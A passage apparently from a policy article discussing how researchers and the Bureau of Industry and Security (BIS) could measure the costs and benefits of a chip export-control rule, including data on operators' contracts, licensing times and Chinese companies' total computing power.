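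To make this comparison, researchers would need each operator's orders, delivery dates, loan terms and cancelled contracts from before and after November 19. They would also need to know whether the chips then sat in a warehouse, which is a loss, or went to another tenant, which may not be. Operators could report their spending on customer checks separately from legal fees for license applications. BIS could publish the number of applications for each country, the time it took to decide them and the share it approved, without naming the applicants.

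The rule's benefit will be harder to measure than its costs. Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule leaves open how the government will judge whether enforcement has succeeded. A fall in Malaysia's server imports, one of the signs Garcia Herrero suggests watching, could mean less smuggling, fewer Chinese tenants or just slow licensing. A better measure would be the total computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they get from Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and rentals in the United States.
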